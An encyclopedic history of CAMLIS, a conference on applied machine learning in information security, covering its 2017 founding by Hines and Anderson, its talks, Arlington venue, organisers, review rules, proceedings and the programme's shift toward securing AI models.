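# CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security: founding and history

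## Why CAMLIS was founded and what happened at the first meeting

The Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) is a small annual conference for people who use machine learning to protect computers, networks and data from misuse and attack. Keegan Hines and Hyrum Anderson, data scientists who have worked in the security industry, started it in 2017. It has met in Arlington, Virginia, since 2021.

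### The work of security data scientists

CAMLIS grew out of security data science, an occupation that was still fairly new in 2017. Security data scientists build statistical or machine-learning tools for security work, usually at a company or government agency. Many worked on malware classifiers, models that label a file or program as malicious or harmless. Antivirus products had long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each recognise a small family of known malicious programs. Signatures are of little use against new malware, which appears in enormous numbers. To train a classifier, developers use a large collection of labelled files and adjust the model until it gives the malicious ones high scores, hoping that new malware will be similar enough to score highly too. Other security data scientists looked for phishing emails, or for intruders moving through a company's network.

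Security data rarely resemble the data in a textbook machine learning exercise, where the set of labelled examples is fixed and future examples are assumed to look like past ones. *USENIX Security and AI Networking Conference* (Parker-Wood, 2018) records how several practitioners explained the difference at ScAINet, a one-day symposium. Andrew Gardner, head of machine learning at the security company Symantec, described attacks as rare events with an adversary behind them, buried in noisy, mostly private data. Elie Bursztein of Google observed that training data for security go out of date quickly, because phishing emails change all the time, whereas a cat looks much as it did a century ago.

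Adversaries also react to detectors, which makes the usual way of testing them less reliable. Companies often try a new model on a small share of users and then extend it to everyone. David Freeman of Facebook warned that if abuse falls after that, the company cannot tell whether the spammers gave up or found a way around the model. He advised running a new model in "shadow mode", where it scores traffic without acting on the scores, so that spammers learn nothing from it.

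The rarity of attacks also causes the base-rate problem. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9, or about 10,000.
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9), or about one in a thousand.

Even with a detector that is 99% accurate, an analyst will find roughly a thousand alerts for every attack. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on about 99.999% of events and catch no attacks. Catching the last 1% of attacks would add only a tenth of one true alert. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and for half of the alerts to be real, it would have to drop from one harmless event in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand.

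The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. According to Parker-Wood's report, Bayan Bruss of the bank Capital One said that one email in 4,500 was phishing. On a million such emails, the same detector would raise about 10,200 alerts, and about 220 of them, or one in 46, would be real. Capital One used a model to sort suspicious emails before its analysts saw them, which cut the analysts' workload by 70%. In *Ask Me Anything*, Filar, Seymour and Park (2017) described the same burden from the perspective of a security vendor, Endgame. They wrote that security products overwhelm users with alerts without the context needed to deal with them, and that experienced staff are in short supply.

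### The founders and their reasons

Both founders had spent years on such problems. Hines earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Texas at Austin in 2014 and moved straight into security. According to his CV, he first worked on a programme on machine learning for cyber defence run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. From 2015 to 2017 he built anomaly detection for computer networks at IronNet Cybersecurity. In 2017 he joined Capital One, where his projects included malware detection. That year he also began teaching graduate courses at Georgetown University as an adjunct. The CV does not give the month he moved from IronNet to Capital One, so his main post at the time of the first CAMLIS is uncertain. The conference programme listed him under Georgetown.

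Anderson trained as an electrical engineer, with a doctorate in signal processing, and worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, Mandiant and FireEye before joining Endgame. He was technical director of data science there in July 2017, when he spoke at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. The abstract of his talk, *Your model isn't that special* (Anderson, 2017), illustrates what concerned practitioners. Free software libraries had made it possible to build a deep-learning malware model in a few lines of code, but Anderson argued that making one good enough to sell depended more on the data than on the model. That lesson comes from building products, and a conference that rewards new algorithms has little room for it.

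The reasons for founding CAMLIS come from one account, *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, which Hines wrote shortly after the first meeting. He wrote that he and Anderson knew of many conferences on cybersecurity and many on machine learning, but that "the overlap of the two is sparse and difficult to find". They wanted a conference devoted solely to that overlap, and they wanted to use it to build a community of data scientists who worked on security problems. Hines writes "we" when he gives these reasons, so Anderson presumably agreed, but the wording and emphasis are Hines's.

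### Was the overlap really sparse?

The claim is too strong if it is about the number of meetings. AISec, a peer-reviewed workshop on artificial intelligence and security, met for the tenth time in 2017. In September of that year, the US Army Research Office held a workshop in Palo Alto on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. In their slides in *ARO Workshop on Adversarial Learning*, McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues (2017) ask which weaknesses are general and which come from particular techniques. Another academic workshop invited papers on how machine learning could help with intrusion detection and other forms of defence (Auburn University, 2017).

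In December the subject reached NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences, in a one-day workshop. In *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, its organisers, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues, wrote that they wanted to bring experts from the two communities together, which sounds much like Hines's purpose. But they were mainly concerned with how to secure machine-learning systems themselves, and noted that the field still lacked clear formal definitions of security for such systems. They mentioned malware and intrusion detection mainly to show why the question mattered. The workshop promised in its *Call for Papers* (2017) to judge technical submissions on novelty and scientific quality, and its programme committee included many researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, so an engineer with a useful account of why a detector failed at a customer's site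 would have had a hard time there.

Commercial security conferences had also taken up machine learning. Fernick and Crowley (2017) spoke at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in February 2017, and described their talk as part of a "very well attended" stream on applying machine learning to security problems. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against the founders' claim, since RSA drew people from industry, whom CAMLIS also hoped to attract. But the stream was only one part of a large event, and someone who wanted two days of technical discussion with other security data scientists would not have found it there.

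The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Academic workshops and sessions at industry events covered the overlap, but a separate conference for practitioners was hard to find. Others in the field saw a similar gap soon afterwards. Howard (2018) argued in a January talk, *Some Thoughts on Deep Learning and Infosec*, that the security community was making poor use of methods that academics understood well. Gardner told the ScAINet audience that "as communities, we have tended to work apart". Neither was neutral, since Howard was a founder of an institute that promotes deep learning and Gardner, like Hines, was introducing a new conference. Still, their agreement makes it less likely that Hines had simply overlooked what already existed.

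ScAINet, the USENIX Security and AI Networking Conference, is the closest parallel to CAMLIS. USENIX, an association for computing professionals, held it in Atlanta on 11 May 2018, with Symantec as founding sponsor. It consisted of invited talks, had one chair from a university and one from industry, and drew 122 people. Parker-Wood, who helped to organise it, presented it as a complement to peer-reviewed venues. The first Deep Learning and Security Workshop, which had solicited papers, followed two weeks later (IEEE, *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop*, 2018). CAMLIS was thus slightly earlier than others in a small group of new meetings.

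### The first meeting

Hines and Anderson organised the conference at rather short notice. By Hines's account, they still secured several sponsors, over a dozen speakers and about 100 attendees from both coasts of the United States. No registration count supports the attendance figure, but it is plausible because ScAINet drew a similar crowd a few months later.

The exact date and venue could not be established. Hines mentions neither, and the conference's own list of talks includes only the year. Some of the speakers worked in or near Washington, at Endgame's office in Arlington and at ZeroFOX in Baltimore. This is consistent with a meeting in the region where CAMLIS later settled, but it is not evidence of where the first one took place.

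CAMLIS's *2017 Presentations* (2017) lists eleven talks and a panel discussion. One talk had two presenters, which makes twelve named people. This fits Hines's "over a dozen" if the panel added at least one more. Most speakers whose employers are known worked for security companies or government contractors. No employer is on record for Lauren Deason, Catherine Edwards or David Pekarek.

Two talks covered malware detection, and both were about neural networks. In most malware classifiers, an expert first chose the features, the measurable properties of a file that the model would examine. The field was divided over whether this step was still necessary. In *Representation Learning for Malware Classification*, Jeffrey Johns of FireEye instead fed each file's raw bytes into a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the sequence and learns during training which patterns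 matter. The network performed on par with traditional models, whereas in image recognition learned features had already surpassed hand-crafted ones. Johns also tested how much expert features helped the network, and said the method was feasible because the industry had a large stock of labelled malware. Labelled data on that scale is rare in security. In an abstract for another edition of CAMLIS, Anderson wrote that hand-crafted features still dominated malware analysis but that the newer methods were steadily improving.

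Rich Harang of Sophos started from the constraint that a detector has to fit on the customer's machine, which academic researchers seldom have to consider. In *Estimating weight sharing in multi-task networks via approximate Fisher information*, Harang considered merging two related detection tasks into one network, which saves space only if both tasks use the same internal weights. Fisher information measures, roughly, how sensitive a model's predictions are to a small change in a weight. Harang could use an approximation of it to estimate how much the tasks shared in each layer, and so choose a suitable network size.

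In *Parallelized Hyperparameter Optimization for Machine Learning Models*, Hines spoke about how to tune machine learning models. Some malware contacts its operators through web addresses that an algorithm generates in bulk, so blocking any single address achieves little. These addresses are harder to detect when the algorithm combines dictionary words, because they look ordinary. Deep networks can detect them, but someone must first choose settings such as the number of layers, and testing each choice may take a long training run. Hines described a platform that ran many of these tests at once on a cluster of graphics processors. It could try every combination of settings or use earlier results to choose the most promising ones.

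The largest group of talks dealt with network activity. Ruslan Vaulin of Sqrrl wanted to find skilled intruders in terabytes of log data a day. Most activities, whether by ordinary users or intruders, consist of many related actions and typically span hundreds or thousands of log records. In *A New Kind of Deep Learning*, Vaulin therefore proposed classifying at several scales, from single records through sequences of records to patterns across many machines, to reduce false positives. In *A Data Pipeline for Behavioral Clustering and Classification in Enterprise Networks*, Pekarek first grouped machines with similar behaviour to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Edwards looked for anomalies in user behaviour, and Deason looked for signs of automation and coordination over time.

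In *Spill Trees at Scale with Hierarchical Divisive Clustering*, Nathan Danneman of Data Machines noted that analysts often trust a model more when it offers a clear comparison, such as "this login resembles these known cases". Nearest-neighbour methods offer such comparisons, but comparing every item with every other becomes unworkable on large data, because doubling the data quadruples the work. Danneman instead clustered the data into a tree first and then searched only among neighbours and their neighbours. The applications included stolen credentials and look-alike web domains.

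In *Slowly going down*, Melissa Kilby of Booz Allen Hamilton and Patrick Dwyer studied slow denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker ties up a web server with many unfinished requests. Each request looks legitimate, and the server merely seems busy. They built a testbed with simulated customers and attackers, and placed sensors at several levels, from the operating system to the user's experience. Their models ran in a cascade, in which the first stage detected whether the application was under attack, and later stages separated the attacker's connections from genuine ones and identified the type of attack. DARPA funded the research.

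Philip Tully of ZeroFOX, who had come to security from research on models of neural circuits, covered threats on social media. In *Lean, Data-Driven Social Media Security*, he described a workflow for classifying text, images and behaviour while attackers kept changing their methods. He also showed how machine learning could aid red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for failures, by automating attacks such as phishing messages aimed at a particular person. Richard Seymour, Anderson's colleague at Endgame, discussed conversational interfaces for security work. That July, he had published a paper with Filar and Park on Artemis, a system that let analysts query security data from individual computers in ordinary language instead of through a complicated console.

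No title on the list concerns attacks on machine-learning models, the main theme at NIPS that December. The speakers treated machine learning as a tool for defenders, and much of their effort went into making it small, fast or intelligible enough to use. The panel, "From Theory to Product", was also practical. Its members and their arguments are not on record, but ScAINet closed with a similar panel the following May, *AI in Security, Gaps Between Theory and Practice*. The panellists, Hunt, Krasser and colleagues, all came from security companies. They discussed how to explain the value of machine learning to a business, and when an older, proven technique is the better choice.

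## The annual meetings since 2018: places, organisers, size and cost

Hines ended his account of the first meeting by saying he was already excited to start work on CAMLIS 2018. That meeting went ahead, and six more followed by the end of 2025. The table leaves out 2020 because CAMLIS lists no meeting for that year.

| Year | Date | Venue | Listed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | 21, including 2 keynotes |
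| 2019 | 25–26 October | Washington, D.C. (building unknown) | 19 |
| 2021 | 4–5 November | Sands Capital, Arlington | 22 |
| 2022 | 20–21 October | Arlington (building unknown) | Unknown |
| 2023 | 19–20 October | 1000 Wilson Boulevard, Arlington (Sands Capital's address) | 20, including 2 keynotes |
| 2024 | 24–25 October | Arlington (building unknown) | 18, including 2 keynotes and a keynote panel |
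| 2025 | 22–24 October | Sands Capital, Arlington | Unknown |

The counts come from CAMLIS's own pages: *2018 Presentations*, the online programme of CAMLIS (2019), *2021 Presentations*, *2023 Presentations* and *2024 Presentations*. Raff and Rudd edited a volume of 14 papers for 2025, but it is a poor guide to the number of talks because CAMLIS also accepts talks without a full paper. The speakers listed in CAMLIS's *2025 Keynotes* include Nathaniel Fick and Niloofar Mireshghallah, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University.

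### Washington, and a year without a meeting

Very little is recorded about the 2018 meeting beyond its speakers and their titles. It probably lasted two days, since the keynotes, by Alexander Kott and Maya Gupta, are first and twelfth on the list, which would fit if each opened a day. It is unclear whether the meeting was in Washington, where the next one was held.

The conference's own documents give different dates for the 2019 meeting. The call for submissions from CAMLIS (2019) gives 24–25 October in Washington, with no named building and no official hotel. The online programme lists the talks on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 October. Its dates are more likely to be right, since it is the later document and gives a time for every talk, but they are not certain, because every meeting from 2021 onwards fell on weekdays.

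The 2019 programme also seems incomplete. It starts at 10:15 on the first morning and skips from Session 3 to Session 5. A missing keynote probably explains the late start. An attendee's notes, *Aleatha Parker-Wood, PhD Keynote HuMu, Symantec, many security-related patents*, begin with a keynote on protecting the privacy of people whose data train a model, given by Parker-Wood, who had helped to organise ScAINet the year before. The next talks in the notes, by Felipe Ducau of Sophos and Lara Dedic of Novetta, are the first two in the programme. The notes do not mention CAMLIS, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. Counting the keynote, there were probably at least 20 talks. Session 4 may have been for posters, which the call had invited, but this is unconfirmed.

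The menu of past conferences on the CAMLIS website skips 2020. The obvious explanation is the COVID-19 pandemic, which stopped most in-person conferences that year. But there is no known statement from the organisers, and it is unclear whether they cancelled a meeting or never planned one. The wording of the 2021 call is consistent with the pandemic as the cause, since it described the poster session as "live and in-person" and the 2019 call did not.

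### The move to Arlington

The call from CAMLIS (2021) listed the venue as Sands Capital Management, an investment firm on the 30th floor of 1000 Wilson Boulevard in Arlington, Virginia, across the Potomac River from Washington. GovEvents' *Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS)*, an entry in a directory of events for government staff, listed the same floor for 2023, and GovEvents listed it again for 2025. The published proceedings for 2022 and 2024 give only Arlington as the location. Those meetings were probably in the same offices, though they may have been in a different building nearby.

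It is not on record why Sands Capital, an investment firm, hosts the conference, and it is unclear whether the firm charges for the space. The location suits the intended audience. Calls for submissions have long invited people from government research labs, national laboratories and federally funded research centres, many of whom live in Washington or travel there routinely. Lisa Einstein of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, gave one of the keynotes in 2024.

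No date, venue or organisers for a 2026 meeting have been found, and the available listings stop at 2025. CAMLIS normally meets in October or early November, so a 2026 meeting would probably have taken place by December of that year. For a conference of this size, a missing listing is only weak evidence that it did not meet.

### Who has run the conference

It is uncertain who joined Hines and Anderson as organisers in 2018 and 2019. From 2021, CAMLIS published proceedings of accepted papers, and the editors of each volume roughly indicate who was in charge.

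Edward Raff of Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, edited all five volumes of the *Proceedings of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security*, which cover the 2021 to 2025 meetings. Sagar Samtani of Indiana University edited the first four with him. Those four volumes each came out the year after the meeting. Their co-editors were Anderson, by then at Microsoft, for the 2021 meeting; Lauren Deason of Meta for 2022; Deason and Ethan Rudd of Google for 2023; and Rudd and Rachel Allen of Nvidia for 2024. Raff and Rudd edited the 2025 volume by themselves.

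The four editors of the volume from the 2023 meeting seem to have organised the meeting too. *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security (CAMLIS)*, a notice from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes the meeting as "hosted by" Meta, Indiana University, Booz Allen and Google. These are the editors' employers, in the order in which the volume names the editors. The volume came out only the following March, so the notice was presumably based on an earlier list of organisers. The word "hosted" more likely reflects where the organisers worked than any formal backing from the four institutions, since the list matches the editors' employers and the meeting was held on Sands Capital's floor.

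There is no such check for the other years. The number of editors fell from four to two in 2025, but the conference website announced a dinner for speakers and volunteers (CAMLIS, 2025), so the two editors had help with the three-day event.

Three of the later editors first came to CAMLIS through its programme. Deason spoke at the first meeting in 2017 and helped edit the papers from the 2022 meeting. Rudd, then at Sophos, co-authored Ducau's 2019 talk on describing malware with tags and returned as a speaker in 2021. Allen, already at Nvidia, spoke in 2019 about speeding up the sorting of security alerts. Their move from presenting to organising is what one would expect if the founders had succeeded in building a community. Two other editors, Raff and Samtani, are not on the speaker lists for 2017, 2018 or 2019, but those lists mostly leave out co-authors, and either may have attended without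 speaking.

Samtani is also the only editor whom the volumes list with a university post. No author on the 2019 programme gave a university as employer. Eighteen of the 19 talks came from companies, including four from FireEye, and the other came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. An academic editor may have helped CAMLIS reach universities as it began to publish papers, though no organiser has given this as a reason.

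The founders became less prominent but did not leave altogether. Anderson gave a talk in 2018 and edited only the 2021 volume, and Hines edited none. In 2024 both were back on the programme, Hines with a talk and Anderson on the keynote panel with Ram Shankar Siva Kumar. The underlying address of the conference website contains Hines's name, which suggests that he set the site up but does not show that he was still helping to run the conference in 2025.

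### Sponsors and price

CAMLIS has had outside funding from the start, but it is hard to say from whom. Hines mentioned "several" sponsors in 2017 without naming them, and the conference was still inviting sponsors to get in touch in 2025. GovEvents lists one sponsor for that year, "Meta Technical Sales, Inc.", without confirmation from the conference. The similar name is no reason to assume the firm is Meta, Deason's employer. GovEvents' 2023 entry leaves the sponsors section blank.

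In 2019 the organisers offered a small number of travel grants to students, with preference for those presenting. The 2021 call contained no mention of grants. Without a budget or a list of sponsors, it is impossible to say what share of the costs attendees pay.

Ticket prices are on record for 2023, when GovEvents listed general admission at $200, and 2025, when it listed "CAMLIS Main" at $399.99, twice as much. Inflation explains very little of the increase. The 2025 label suggests that the main conference and that year's additional workshop had separate tickets, in which case the extra day does not explain the increase either. But the listings do not show what each ticket included, or whether students or people who booked early paid less.

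### Has CAMLIS grown?

Attendance is the most direct measure of the conference's size, but the only figure found is Hines's estimate of about 100 people in 2017. The other measures are indirect and give conflicting results.

The number of talks rose sharply after the first year, from 11 and a panel in 2017 to 21 in 2018, and then levelled off. Without keynotes and panels it even appears to fall, from 22 in 2021 to 18 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. That decline is probably an illusion. CAMLIS described itself in 2019 as single-track, which means that only one talk takes place at a time, and each talk had 20 minutes plus up to 10 for discussion. A keynote therefore displaces ordinary talks. Suppose that a keynote or panel lasts an hour and so takes up two half-hour slots:

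- 2017: 11 talks and a panel, or 13 slots.
- 2018: 19 talks and 2 keynotes, or 23 slots.
- 2019: 19 talks and Parker-Wood's keynote, or 21 slots.
- 2021: 22 talks, or 22 slots.
- 2023: 18 talks and 2 keynotes, or 22 slots.
- 2024: 15 talks, 2 keynotes and a panel, or 21 slots.

The programme has stayed much the same size since 2018, whatever reasonable length is assumed for a keynote. It had little room to grow, because 22 slots take 11 hours, or five and a half hours a day over two days, before lunch and breaks. If more people wanted to speak, the organisers would have had to turn more of them away. In 2025 they shortened the discussion to 5 minutes, which would let 26 talks fit into the same 11 hours, but it is unknown whether they used the time that way.

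Of the 21 speakers in 2018, only Harang was also on the 2017 speaker list. In 2021, 18 of the 22 speakers had not appeared on any earlier list, and in 2024 the same was true of 15 of the 20 people named. There is no list for 2022, so the 2024 figure is somewhat too high if some of those 15 spoke that year. Even so, CAMLIS has clearly drawn on a much wider circle than the people who came to the first meeting. This is evidence of reach more than of size, since a conference can have many new speakers every year while attendance stays the same.

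In 2025 the organisers added a third day to the two-day conference for CAMLIS Red, a workshop on the use of AI in day-to-day security work. This is the best evidence of expansion since 2018, because they had to find speakers and an audience for another day. They evidently saw demand for a different kind of talk, but attendance at the workshop is not on record.

The higher price could mean that more people wanted to come than the venue could hold, that costs had risen, or that sponsors were paying less. At $200 a ticket, 100 people would bring in $20,000, almost the same as 50 people at $399.99, so the price is compatible even with a much smaller audience. CAMLIS has also kept returning to one floor of an office building, which limits how many people can attend.

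The organisers Samtani, Raff and Anderson still called CAMLIS "an emerging venue" in *Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, an editorial about work that followed the 2021 meeting.

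## How talks and papers are submitted, reviewed and published

CAMLIS at first asked only for a short abstract and a talk, which suited its early speakers, most of whom worked for companies. Academics call such a venue non-archival, whereas an archival venue publishes accepted papers in a permanent volume that others can cite. Since 2021, authors have been able to choose either format.

### Why skip the paper?

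No organiser has publicly given a reason for doing without papers, but the working conditions of company researchers suggest several. A paper takes weeks to write, and an employer that sells malware detectors has little reason to pay for that time. A good paper also reveals a lot. If it describes a classifier's training data, its features and the cases it misses, competitors can copy the method and malware authors can look for the gaps. A speaker can talk about the same project and leave out the sensitive parts.

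Researchers who want to publish may also prefer a talk because archival venues generally refuse work already published in another archival venue. A paper in a small conference's proceedings can therefore rule out a larger conference later, but a talk usually leaves that option open.

A venue that doesn't publish papers leaves no citable record of the work presented there. Universities weigh publications when they hire and promote, so a talk does less for an academic's career, and other researchers will have trouble finding the work a few years later. The work also doesn't get a full review. For example, an engineer might report that a classifier catches 99% of malware when the test files include near-copies of the training files. The score is then a poor measure of how well the classifier detects new malware. A reviewer with the full paper can check how the author split the data, which a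 short abstract may not mention. Someone in the audience might still ask, but only after the talk has been accepted.

### Abstracts only, 2017 to 2019

The 2019 call is the only detailed set of rules from this period. CAMLIS asked for a title and an abstract of at most 500 words by the end of July, and promised speakers an answer on 19 August. Applicants could propose a talk, a poster or a tutorial. Tutorials were to last 60 minutes and cover a mature machine-learning technique or security problem, and CAMLIS preferred subjects of wide interest. CAMLIS also welcomed work presented elsewhere since January 2019.

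The organisers seem to have been aware of the drawbacks of a talk-only format. They promised to publish recordings of all talks and tutorials. They also "highly encouraged" speakers to document their work afterwards in a blog post, a preprint or published code, but this was voluntary and nobody reviewed the result.

No proceedings volume has been found for 2017, 2018 or 2019. The organisers announced proceedings as "new this year" in their 2021 call, which suggests that there were no earlier volumes. The list of CAMLIS volumes in dblp, a computer science bibliography, starts with 2022, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the 2021 volume. The organisers also described the abstract route in the 2021 call as the one from "prior years", so the 2017 and 2018 meetings probably worked much like the one in 2019.

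### What changed in 2021

In 2021 CAMLIS kept the abstract and added the option of a full paper. A two-page extended abstract could be accepted as a talk or a poster. A full paper could be accepted as either and also appear in the proceedings, which academic search engines such as Google Scholar would be able to index. The organisers preferred papers of 6 to 10 pages and discouraged anything over 12, but set no hard limit.

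Full papers went through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This is meant to keep an author's reputation or employer from influencing the decision, a concern in a field where a few companies supply many of the speakers. Reviewers may sometimes have recognised a project anyway, because the organisers again admitted work that authors had recently presented elsewhere and encouraged authors to put code and data in public repositories. The call promised double-blind review only for papers, and it is unclear how the organisers judged abstracts.

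Reviewers were to judge papers on "methodological novelty" and on their contribution to a particular security application. The novelty criterion is close to the standard of the 2017 NIPS workshop, so CAMLIS had adopted some of the academic standards that its founders had wanted an alternative to. But practitioners could still get a talk accepted by submitting an abstract instead of a paper.

All submissions had to describe clearly the data, model settings, evaluation and performance measures, which are the details that would expose a flawed test like the one above. Sharing code and data remained optional. The organisers wanted it mainly so that others could reproduce the research, but requiring it would probably have excluded companies whose data contain customers' files.

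Submissions closed on 1 September, speakers heard back on 1 October and the conference opened on 4 November. Reviewers therefore had at most a month to read full papers, whereas large machine-learning conferences usually take several months. They may still have reviewed carefully, since a small conference receives far fewer papers, but authors had hardly any time to revise and resubmit before the decision.

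Papers and abstracts led to the same 20-minute talk as in 2019, and the organisers again promised to record the talks for the public. On the first day, Ana-Maria Crețu presented a paper she had written with Shubham Jain and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye at Imperial College London. They studied how people might alter images to avoid detection by client-side scanning, in which software on a user's own device checks images against a list of known illegal ones. The 2019 programme listed no university authors, so this talk is a small sign that the new format appealed to academics, though the team might have come anyway.

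### Two submissions under the 2025 rules

The most recent rules found are for 2025, as no call for 2026 was found. CAMLIS (2025) again invited full-length papers and extended abstracts, but split the review of papers into two stages. Two hypothetical submissions show how this works.

Papers and extended abstracts qualify for submission to CAMLIS if they report experiments in applying machine learning to security. GovEvents lists the deadline for both as 27 June. For example, a university group could submit a 15-page paper on how to detect stolen passwords from login records. An engineer at an antivirus company could test whether a smaller malware classifier can run on customers' laptops without missing more malware, then submit an extended abstract because the employer will not release the data.

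1. The organisers choose the programme. Either submission can become a talk or a poster, so the abstract could earn a talk while the paper earns only a poster.
2. The university group's paper goes through a further review for the proceedings. The engineer's abstract does not, because only full-length papers are eligible.
3. At the conference in October, one author gives each talk. It lasts 20 minutes, with 5 minutes for questions, and the organisers record it for the public.
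4. If the paper passes the further review, it appears in the proceedings. The engineer's work leaves a recording and whatever the engineer chooses to publish elsewhere.

The rules give no date for the further review, so the second and third steps may happen in the other order. They also don't specify whether that review is double-blind, or what happens to a paper that earns a talk but fails the review. Presumably the authors keep their talk, since the first decision is about the programme.

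In 2021 the organisers reviewed each paper for the programme and the proceedings together. Separating the two decisions has an advantage, because a paper can be interesting to hear about before it is ready to publish. The 2025 timetable also left more time for separate decisions, with a deadline nearly 17 weeks before the conference, compared with about nine weeks in 2021.

The shorter discussion matters most to people like the engineer, because audience questions are the main public test of work that never becomes a paper. The time for questions had been halved. As recently as 2023, it was up to 10 minutes, according to CSIAC's notice. The organisers also set up a Slack channel for questions about the sessions, which may have made up for some of the loss.

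### The published volumes

CAMLIS has published five volumes of proceedings. The first four are in CEUR Workshop Proceedings (CEUR-WS), a free online series used mainly by workshops and small conferences. The fifth is in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which also publishes the papers of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

| Meeting | Volume | Published | Papers |
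|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CEUR-WS 3095 | 28 February 2022 | Not established |
| 2022 | CEUR-WS 3391 | 14 May 2023 | 8 |
| 2023 | CEUR-WS 3652 | 18 March 2024 | 13 |
| 2024 | CEUR-WS 3920 | 9 February 2025 | Not established |
| 2025 | PMLR 299 | Not established | 14 |

The dates come from the title pages of the CAMLIS 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 volumes. The counts come from dblp's *CAMLIS 2022* and *CAMLIS 2023* and the contents page of Raff and Rudd's 2025 volume.

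The CEUR-WS volumes came out between three and a half and seven months after the meetings. The 2022 volume took longest, partly because it was published two months after Raff submitted it. Authors may have used the months between the meeting and publication to revise their papers in response to questions, but there is no evidence of how many did.

The published papers are full research papers rather than short write-ups of talks, and they are longer than the organisers asked for in 2021. They average between 15 and 16 pages in the 2022 and 2023 volumes and 22 pages in the 2025 volume. Part of the later increase may come from the new publisher's page layout, and final versions often include appendices.

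The number of submissions is not on record for any year, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Fourteen papers could be a small fraction of the submissions or nearly all of them. The move to PMLR does not show how selective the conference is, because PMLR also publishes workshop volumes. The move probably makes the papers more visible to machine-learning researchers, though the organisers have given no reason for it.

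Raff was an editor of all five volumes and wrote or co-wrote 5 of the 35 papers in the three volumes whose contents are known. This is common in small fields, where the editors are usually active researchers. As a safeguard, someone else normally decides on an editor's own paper. Neither the 2021 call nor the 2025 rules mention how CAMLIS handles such cases.

2023 is the only year with both a list of talks and a count of papers. There were 18 talks, excluding keynotes, and 13 papers. At least 5 of the talks, more than a quarter, therefore have no paper in the volume, and the number is higher if some of the papers were presented as posters.

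### The journal issue

In 2021 CAMLIS partnered with *Digital Threats: Research and Practice*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). According to Samtani and colleagues, authors whose papers were accepted at CAMLIS could also submit their research to the journal's special issue on applied machine learning for information security.

The special issue appeared in March 2024 and probably consists of an editorial and nine articles. In dblp's listing of *Digital Threats*, that month's issue contains the editorial and 11 articles, with a break after the ninth. Such breaks separate other special issues from ordinary articles in the same listing. The topics of the last two articles, testing communication protocols and faking the sender's number on text messages, are consistent with this.

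At least two of the nine papers in the special issue grew out of papers from the 2022 meeting, so the issue was not limited to work from 2021. *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings*, by Rudd, Krisiloff and colleagues, describes a way to reduce each file to a short list of numbers that could serve several malware tasks. The journal version has the same title, one more author and 20 pages instead of 16. The other paper, by Hong, Malinovsky and Damodaran, is about detecting attacks on systems that combine computers with physical machinery. Its journal version has a slightly different title and 21 pages instead of 13. Page counts are a rough guide because the two publishers use different layouts, but the second increase is large enough to suggest that the authors added material.

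The origins of the other seven are less certain. None matches a paper in the 2022 volume, and some may have started as papers from 2021 or had no connection with CAMLIS. Samtani, who wrote the editorial with two others, also co-wrote one of the seven, a short field note about a contest to get phishing pages past machine-learning detectors.

Rudd and colleagues presented their work as a talk or poster in October 2022, published it in the proceedings in May 2023, and published it in a journal in March 2024, about 17 months after the conference. In their case, a paper in the CAMLIS proceedings did not rule out a later journal version. Other journals and conferences have their own rules on earlier publication, and some would require substantial new material.

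### Is CAMLIS archival?

As far as the record shows, the meetings from 2017 to 2019 were non-archival. Since 2021, full papers that pass review become part of a permanent volume. Extended abstracts lead only to a talk or a poster, as do proposals for CAMLIS Red, which has no proceedings. Researchers can therefore still present early results by submitting an extended abstract and keep the full paper for another venue.

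## How the programme moved from malware detection to the security of AI systems

The first CAMLIS, in 2017, listed no talks on attacks against machine-learning models. By 2025, as many published papers were about the security of models as about using machine learning to catch malware and intruders.

### Counting the titles

The table sorts titles by their main subject. "Defence" means machine learning that detects, analyses or responds to threats, together with the data and tools it needs. "Security of models" means attacks on models, protection against them, and tests of how well a model resists misuse. Anything else is "other". The titles come from CAMLIS's 2018 list of talks, its *Program for Friday, October 25th* and *Program for Saturday, October 26th* (both 2019), and the 2025 proceedings. Where a 2019 title was unclear, the table sorts it by its abstract.

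| Year | What the figures count | Defence | Security of models | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Talks | 16 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 2019 | Talks | 15 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| 2025 | Published papers | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |

A few titles could be classified differently. Rebecca Bilbro's 2018 talk on inferring what kind of model is inside a "black box" counts here as security of models because an attacker would want to know this. *ScamAgents*, a 2025 paper by Sanket Badhe on AI agents that simulate scam calls, counts as "other" because the victims are people. Moving either one would change a count by one and would not change the trend.

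A bigger problem is that the 2018 and 2019 figures count talks, while the 2025 figures count only full papers. Academics have more reason to write full papers, and they had been interested in attacks on models for years, so the 2025 talks may have been more about defence than the papers were. The 2024 talks, which are more comparable to the earlier lists, give some reason for caution. According to CAMLIS, they included one by Gary Lopez Munoz on PyRIT, a tool for red teaming generative AI. But David Krisiloff, who had spoken about malware labels in 2018, was still working on malware classification.

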